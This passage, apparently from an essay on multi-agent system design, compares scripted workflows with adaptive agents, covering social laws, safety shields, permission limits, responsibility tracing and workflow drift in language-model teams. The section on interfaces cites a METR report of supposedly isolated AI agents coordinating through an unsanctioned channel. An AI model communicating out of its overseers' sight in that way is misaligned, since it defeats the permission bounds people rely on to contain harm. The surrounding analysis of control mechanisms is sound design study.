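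A designer can also start with the fixed workflow and call on something more flexible only when needed. Some of the programs in Kumar and colleagues' study work this way. If the program can't handle an input, it returns no answer and the system passes the input to a language model. The researchers tell the model that writes these programs that no answer is better than a wrong one, because the system can't recover once it accepts a wrong answer. If the system noticed every change, it would match the fixed workflow on unchanged jobs and the agent on changed ones. Each change it misses reduces that advantage, and the ToolMaze results suggest that it would often miss changes when the only sign is a plausible but false value.

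## Predictability and what adaptation costs

A system that passes difficult inputs to a more flexible one may complete more jobs, but nobody can list in advance everything the flexible part might do. This suggests that resilience has a price:

1. A script lists every action, so an engineer can check all of them before execution.
2. An adaptive agent chooses its actions in response to what it observes, so it may act in ways nobody listed.
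3. A group can recover from a perturbation nobody foresaw only if its agents can act in ways nobody listed.
4. The group therefore gains resilience only by giving up predictability.

This is a fair argument that adaptation makes actions harder to predict. It does not follow that adaptation makes it harder to predict what the group will achieve, which an observer may care about more.

### Predictable actions and predictable outcomes

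Suppose a heater keeps a room 40°C warmer than the air outside when it runs all the time, and 20°C warmer when it runs half the time. A designer who expects 0°C outside can script the heater to run for five minutes in every ten, or install a thermostat set to 20°C.

| Outside | Script: time on | Script: room | Thermostat: time on | Thermostat: room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10°C | 50% | 10°C | 75% | About 20°C |
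| 0°C | 50% | 20°C | 50% | About 20°C |
| 10°C | 50% | 30°C | 25% | About 20°C |

A thermostat makes the room temperature predictable, but predicting when the heater will switch on requires a weather forecast. A script sets the heater's schedule in advance, so the forecast is needed to predict the room temperature instead. The thermostat also has limits, since the heater can't keep up below −20°C and direct sunlight on the thermostat will leave the house cold. But it works over a range of weather, while the script works at only one outdoor temperature.

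An engineer can learn what the agents will do by checking their script, but can predict the results only if the world matches the model. At the Orlando drone show, it did not. Adaptive agents act in ways nobody listed, but a designer can sometimes prove that a property holds for everything they might do. For example, the proof that robots under a dependency graph never collide covers every pattern of delays. Models of a swarm's average behaviour also predict deliveries without predicting any robot's position.

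Predictable actions still matter to a person walking between moving robots, or to a controller who has to approve their routes. They also matter when nobody has proved what the outcomes will be, as is usual with learned policies and language models. In such cases, designers often rule out some actions and let agents choose among the rest.

### Social laws

In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) looked for a middle way between programming every robot centrally and letting the robots sort out each conflict as it arises. One programmer can't realistically control a hundred robots that belong to different people, and would have to revise the programs whenever a robot joined or left. But robots without shared rules might have to negotiate at every step. A rule that every robot keeps to the right prevents head-on collisions without a central controller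 or negotiation.

Formally, a social law is a set of pairs, each consisting of an action and a condition under which agents must not take it. A law is useful if an agent in any important state has a legal plan for reaching any other important state, whatever the other law-abiding agents do. A law that is too loose lets agents block each other, but a ban on all movement would stop deliveries as well as collisions.

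In the two main examples, robots on a grid with *n* rows and *n* columns receive new destinations at random times. Here *t* is the time a robot would need for a journey if it were alone.

| | Traffic Law 1 | Traffic Law 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What a robot can sense | Nothing | Other robots up to one cell away |
| Movement | Every robot follows the same winding loop through all the cells | One-way streets divide the grid into blocks, and the first robot to reach a junction goes first |
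| What a robot decides | Nothing | The order of its stops and its route along the streets |
| Collisions | None | None |
| Longest journey time | About *n*² steps | *t* + 2*n* steps, plus smaller terms |

Traffic Law 1 is a script, since each robot's position depends only on where it started and how long it has been moving. Robots can still reach new destinations because the loop passes through every cell, but a robot may have to travel round the entire grid to reach a cell next door. On a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, a journey can take up to a million steps. Under Traffic Law 2, a robot can reach a destination 1,000 steps away in roughly 3,000 steps. An observer can no longer predict its route, but both laws guarantee that robots won't collide.

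Simple traffic rules such as giving way to the right soon lead to deadlocks, so Shoham and Tennenholtz's faster law also limits how often a robot may turn and prescribes where it enters, waits and leaves within each block. Their guarantee holds only for a sparse grid, with no more than about √*n* robots. They also found that the long waits become unnecessary if a robot can restart quickly after a stop, so better motors might help more than a sophisticated communication system. If the first move after a stop takes 1.5 times as long as an ordinary one, journeys take only about 1.5 times as long as they would for a robot alone.

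Finding a useful law is NP-complete in general. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a problem about laws. The puzzle is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause is satisfied. Each variable corresponds to two opposite actions, and each action works only if the law forbids the other. The agent must pass through a chain of states, one per clause, and in each state there are three actions that might move it to the next. A useful law must leave at least one working action in every state, so finding such a law solves the puzzle.

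The problem can be solved in polynomial time if each state allows few moves, only a fixed number of destinations matter, and the agent can reach each of them by a short plan whose course it can predict exactly. Designers can also accept a long calculation because they need to do it only once, as long as the system stays the same.

The guarantees assume that every agent obeys. If a robot breaks down under Traffic Law 1, the next one will hit it, since neither can sense the other. Under Traffic Law 2, the robots behind it would stop and queue, which would prevent a crash but halt deliveries on that street. Shoham and Tennenholtz leave open how much damage disobedient agents could do.

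### Shields

*Follow the STARs* (2025) defines a shield as a mechanism that monitors the actions an agent proposes and overrides them only when the system would otherwise be certain to violate a formal specification, now or later. An example of such a specification is "never hit an obstacle".

1. An engineer writes the rule and a simplified model of the environment.
2. A program marks every state that breaks the rule. It then marks any state from which all available actions lead to marked states, and repeats this until it finds no more.
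3. During execution, the agent proposes an action. If the action leads to a marked state, the shield substitutes one that doesn't.

The second step makes the shield act early enough. Suppose a robot has been moving at three cells per timestep and can change its speed by only one in each timestep. Five free cells separate it from a parked robot. If it keeps its speed for another timestep, it hits nothing, but only two free cells are left. It then needs three cells to stop, because it can slow only to two and then to one. The shield therefore blocks a speed of three and allows a speed of two, which leaves three free cells, enough for the robot to stop.

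*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) presents a method for building shields automatically from rules in temporal logic, a notation for what must always, never or eventually happen. The shield uses only the learning algorithm's inputs and outputs, so the rule can be simple even when the policy is complex. In the experiments, shielded agents always did at least as well as unshielded ones, and shielding usually improved learning.

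The main drawback is that the designer has to build a model of the environment, which the researchers argue is unavoidable when the safe actions depend on the environment's state. The safety guarantee also holds only to the extent that the model is accurate. If the model treats all obstacles as stationary, the guarantee does not hold when a person walks towards the robot.

Groups of robots are harder to shield than single robots. When two robots on either side of a free cell both try to enter it, each robot's own shield detects that the cell is free and lets the robot in, so they collide. A central shield could prevent this, but it needs reliable links to all the robots and a model of their joint state. With 100 cells and four speeds, one robot has 400 possible states and ten robots have about 10<sup>26</sup> joint states. A social law that sets which robot goes first would let each robot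 use a much smaller shield.

### Interfaces and permissions

Teams of language-model agents rarely have an environment model good enough for a shield, but designers can still set fixed rules for what the agents can access and how they hand off work, as LATTE does with its task graph.

Suppose a customer-service team of AI agents can read any order and write any reply, but can pay refunds only through a program that accepts an order number and an amount. The program rejects any refund above $50 and stops after 40 refunds a day, so the team can lose at most $2,000 a day through refunds. The designer can set this limit without predicting what any agent will do.

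The limit also delays honest work, because a customer who is owed $80 has to wait for a person. Permissions that are harmless separately can be harmful together. For example, an agent allowed to read customers' addresses and send emails can leak the addresses. The bound holds only if agents have no other way to act or communicate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes supposedly isolated agents that coordinated through an unsanctioned channel.

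### Tracing responsibility

When a group misbehaves despite the limits placed on it, somebody has to find out which agents are responsible. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) tested a method for doing this while the system is running. The agents were simulated learners in two simple games, not language models.

1. Each agent logs what it observed, what it did and what reward it received.
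2. A program draws an arrow from an earlier event to a later one if the first helps to predict the second.
3. When something goes wrong, the program finds every chain of arrows that leads to it from an agent's action. A chain of length *L* counts 0.8<sup>*L*</sup> towards that agent's responsibility, and the program scales the totals so that they add up to 1.
4. To detect trouble, the program keeps a running total of how far a measure of harm exceeds its normal level. It raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.
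5. The program then reduces the rewards of the most responsible agents or overrides their actions.

If agent A's action leads directly to the harm and agent B's leads to it through a chain of three arrows, their weights are 0.8 and 0.512, so A bears 61% of the responsibility and B 39%. An arrow means only that one event predicts another, so two agents that respond to the same outside event could appear to influence each other.

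The median alarm came 71 steps after some agents had turned hostile or faulty, and a quarter of alarms came more than 177 steps after. When 10% of agents were faulty, the agent ranked as most responsible was faulty 97% of the time. This rate is far better than chance, but it covers only cases in which the method produced a score.

Identifying the agents responsible did not stop most of the misconduct. In one game, agents share a limited resource and break a rule if they take too much at once. The table gives the results for 50 agents, none of them deliberately faulty.

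| | Share of actions that broke the rule | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 75.4% | 2.449 |
| Tracing, with penalties and overrides | 62.6% | 2.475 |
| A fixed limit on what each agent can take | 0% | 2.600 |

The fixed limit prevents every violation by construction, and its higher welfare comes entirely from avoided fines, not from better use of the resource. Each violation carries a fine of 0.2, so the 75.4% violation rate under ordinary learning lowers average welfare by 0.151, which is the whole gap between ordinary learning and the fixed limit. In the other game, agents contribute to a common fund that benefits everyone. With 50 agents, a fixed minimum contribution raised average welfare from 1.325 to 1.562, an increase too large for avoided fines to explain.

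Agents in the resource game broke the rule 75.4% of the time with penalties alone and 62.7% with overrides alone, so the overrides accounted for practically all of the benefit. These results do not support Alqithami's conclusion that small penalties are enough to control harmful behaviour. A designer who can write the rule down should therefore enforce it directly. Tracing is still useful for working out which agent to repair, since the fixed limit does not show this.

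### When the same request produces a different workflow

Language-model teams add another kind of unpredictability, because the same request can lead to different actions on different days. An average success rate doesn't show this. Suppose two systems each complete 90% of jobs. One always completes the same nine jobs out of ten and fails the tenth. The other has a 90% chance of success on every attempt at any job. If a company runs every job eight times, the consistent system succeeds all eight times on 90% of the jobs, and the other does so on only 43% (0.9<sup>8</sup>). The company can also learn which jobs the consistent system fails and give them to a person.

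Published comparisons mostly report averages, so there is little direct evidence on how fixed and adaptive teams compare in predictability. The closest evidence comes from *WORKFLOWPERTURB* (Kanda, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than two years of operating a system called LLexus. Its agents turn a written troubleshooting guide into a workflow for dealing with computer failures. An engineer reviews the workflow once, and LLexus then runs it whenever that kind of failure occurs. Most of the difficult reasoning therefore happens before the emergency. As with hand-built workflows, the engineer's time per run falls as the workflow is reused.

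This saving depends on the workflow staying the same. Kanda and colleagues report that when engineers rerun the same request, switch to a newer language model or reorganise the agents' instructions, the new workflow often differs substantially from the approved one. They don't say how often this happens or how many of the new versions would have failed. Engineers can't review every version by hand, so they need an automatic way to tell harmless differences from dangerous ones.

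To test automatic measures, the researchers took 4,973 reference workflows and had language models make nine altered versions of each. In each version, the models either removed, merged or paraphrased 10%, 30% or 50% of the steps. A good measure's score should fall as more steps are removed, but should not change when steps are paraphrased.

| Average score (1 is a perfect match) | 10% of steps | 30% | 50% |
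|---|---|---|---|
| **Steps removed** | | | |
| Structure (matching steps and connections) | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Shared words (BLEU) | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| **Steps reworded** | | | |
| Structure | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Shared words (BLEU) | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A BLEU score of about 0.5 could mean that 30% of the steps are missing or that half have been harmlessly reworded. The structural score is better, and Kanda and colleagues suggest flagging any workflow that scores below 0.75. But this threshold misses 41.6% of the workflows that have lost 30% of their steps, and it flags 21.5% of the workflows that have only had half their steps reworded.

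The misses are easy to explain. One of the two structural measures combines the share of the new workflow's steps that match the reference (*p*) with the share of the reference's steps that survive (*r*):

$$F_1=\frac{2pr}{p+r}$$

The median workflow in the benchmark has six steps. If two disappear and the other four stay intact, *p* is 1 and *r* is 4/6, so the workflow passes with a score of 0.8, even if one of the lost steps makes a backup.

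GPT-4o hardly distinguishes the loss of 30% of a workflow's steps from the loss of 50%, which Kanda and colleagues consider a weakness. But an engineer who only has to decide whether to review a workflow needs to separate damage from rewording, and GPT-4o does this best on average. This result may somewhat overstate its ability, because GPT-4o also made most of the altered versions. Each comparison costs about a cent or less.

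The benchmark measures how closely a workflow resembles an approved one, not whether it works. The researchers didn't run any of the altered versions, 86% of the references come from household and how-to tasks, and the alterations don't include wrong tools or steps in the wrong order. A low score could also be a false alarm, because the new version might be an improvement. The results show that engineers can't yet rely on these measures to approve regenerated workflows automatically, which is a good reason to keep using a workflow that a person has checked.

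### When mistakes cannot be undone

The case for scripts is strongest for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting records, transferring money or giving a patient a drug. Recovering well from errors is no advantage if the first error is permanent, and an alarm 71 steps later is too late. A high average success rate also helps little, because later successes don't restore what was lost. With a script, a reviewer can examine each action before it happens. A shield or a social law excludes only what its designer thought to forbid, but a script also excludes dangers that nobody thought of, as long as conditions are as expected, because the agents do only what it lists.

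Following a script can also cause irreversible harm. A dose that was right for a patient in the morning may be dangerous if the patient's condition changes by the afternoon. Suppose a script's assumptions fail on 1% of days and it causes permanent harm on half of those days, or one day in 200 overall. An adaptive agent that causes such harm less often is safer, however unpredictable its actions are. But if a check before each run detects 90% of the failed assumptions and cancels the run, the script does harm on only one day in 2,000. The agent then has a much harder standard to meet, provided that cancelling is safe, which it would not be for a patient who needs the drug that day.

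Designers can also guarantee against a specific danger without a script. Traffic Law 2 prevents collisions as completely as Traffic Law 1 and gets robots to their destinations far sooner. This approach works for dangers that a designer can define precisely, such as two robots in the same cell. It works less well for a language-model agent with access to a company's records, because nobody can write down every way to misuse them.

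Most jobs contain only a few irreversible actions, so designers rarely need to script the whole job. An agent investigating a disputed payment can search, calculate and draft replies in whatever order it likes, since a person can correct any of these later. The transfer can follow a short script that checks the account, the amount and the approval, and stops if any of them is wrong. The designer still has to identify the irreversible actions correctly, including sending an email that discloses a customer's address.
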